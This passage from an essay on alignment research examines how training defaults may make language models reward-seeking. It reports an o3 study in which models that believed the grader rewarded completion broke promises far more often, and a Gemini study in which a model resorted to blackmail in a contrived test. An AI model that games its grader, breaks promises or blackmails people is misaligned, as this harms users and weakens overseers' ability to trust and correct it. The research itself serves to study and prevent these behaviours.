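Believing that the grader rewards completion multiplied the odds of the model breaking its promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. The team also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. The results changed comparatively little when the documents instead set users against the company's leadership, or either of them against European law, so the late model had not just become more responsive to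 documents of any kind.

A study of the finished model alone would have found the 78-point gap but could not have linked it to reinforcement learning, because the gap might have been there since pretraining. But all the checkpoints came from one run, so the experiment varied only the amount of training. It can't show whether a stronger KL penalty, a different grader or a different mix of tasks would have produced less reward-seeking.

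The result may well depend on such choices. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test during a training course, using published checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model more reward-seeking. It doesn't refute the original finding, because Olmo 3 differs from o3 in its data, its training tasks and much else, and the cause of the difference in results remains open.

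One way to narrow down the cause is to work out how training spreads a trait that the reward never mentions. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the process follows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $z$ be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w$ be the factor by which training raises or lowers that answer's weight. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in how common the trait is:

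$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Suppose half of a model's answers mention the grader, and 60 percent of those are correct, compared with 40 percent of the rest. If an update doubles the weight of every correct answer, the average weight is 1.5 and the covariance between an answer's weight and whether it mentions the grader is 0.05. The share of answers that mention the grader therefore rises by 0.05/1.5, from 50 to about 53 percent, even though the reward checked only correctness. Such small changes can add up over many updates. Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely tracked what happened in models trained with GRPO.

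Any default setting that changes which answers gain weight can also change the covariance in the equation, and therefore which traits spread. GRPO's division by answer length might do this, since it discourages short wrong answers more strongly than long ones. This is an inference from the formula, and researchers would have to train models with and without the division to test it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, takes up the same problem. It presents a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward.

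A simpler model in the blog post *Physics of RL* helps explain the prediction. Suppose a language model makes 10,000 attempts in training. With 10 environments, it gets 1,000 attempts to learn the tricks particular to each one, but with 1,000 environments it gets only 10. In every environment, though, it can practice working out what the grader rewards, provided that this habit carries over from one to the next. In simulations, adding environments could make up for a very low initial tendency to seek reward. The post lists several unrealistic assumptions, including that learning an environment's tricks never helps a reward-seeking model, and presents the result as a hypothesis to test on real models.

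If the prediction is right, the habit of testing new methods on Qwen models and mathematics problems is a particular concern for alignment. This training is narrow, so it should be less likely to produce reward-seeking than the varied training companies give their agents. A researcher could test ten algorithms in the standard setup, see no reward-seeking with any of them, and wrongly conclude that the choice of algorithm doesn't affect reward-seeking.

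Supervised fine-tuning involves inherited choices too. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind studied a version of Gemini that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. The model was confused about dates and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. By mixing parts of Gemini's training with parts of Olmo's, the researchers traced both behaviors largely to the teacher, the model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the behavior, while deleting the prompts did not. Someone who only filtered the original teacher's answers would have missed the main cause.

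Apollo has changed its priorities for a similar reason. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), it said it would focus on how trends in training shape behavior and make tests of current models its second priority, because those tests can't show what the next generation will do.

### Remedies

The proposal that would take the least work is for papers to give the source of every setting. A table of settings could have a column stating either the range over which the team tuned each value or the source it copied the value from. Readers would then see, for example, that a lambda of 0.95 came from a 2020 paper on 48-token summaries. Some evidence suggests that such rules change what researchers disclose. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), by Joelle Pineau and colleagues, reported that the share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from about half to about three quarters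 when the conference introduced a reproducibility checklist and a code policy in 2019. But disclosure doesn't make anyone run another experiment, and released code is also one of the main ways that untested defaults spread.

Equal tuning budgets address the third premise directly, and they have worked in research on optimizers. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual default. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Kaiyue Wen and colleagues carefully tuned both AdamW and the new optimizers, and the speedup fell to about 1.1 times for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Equal tuning can also favor a new method. In AlgoPerf, a 2024 competition that gave every entrant the same tuning budget, the winning optimizer was about 28 percent faster than a well-tuned baseline.

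Equal tuning budgets are harder to define for RLHF. GRPO has fewer settings than PPO because it has no critic, so the same number of trials covers them more thoroughly. The result can also depend on the size of the budget, since a method that wins after 5 trials may lose after 50. Papers could report the best score after each number of trials, which requires no extra runs.

Funding replications would help with the problem described in the fourth premise, since it pays people for results that journals and conferences may not want. Hugging Face's reproduction of the Stiennon paper recovered details that others would have had to guess, but its settings then became TRL's defaults. If the reproduction had also varied a few of those settings, it would have been less likely to pass them on untested.

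Some replications need little money if developers release enough material. vigji could test Olmo 3 as a course project because Olmo 3's developers had published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. For closed models, outsiders depend on the company's cooperation, as Apollo Research did for the o3 study. Apollo has since announced a pilot with OpenAI toward embedded evaluations. Such access lets outsiders study existing training runs, but someone would have to pay for another run to learn whether a different penalty or mix of tasks would have produced a less reward-seeking model.
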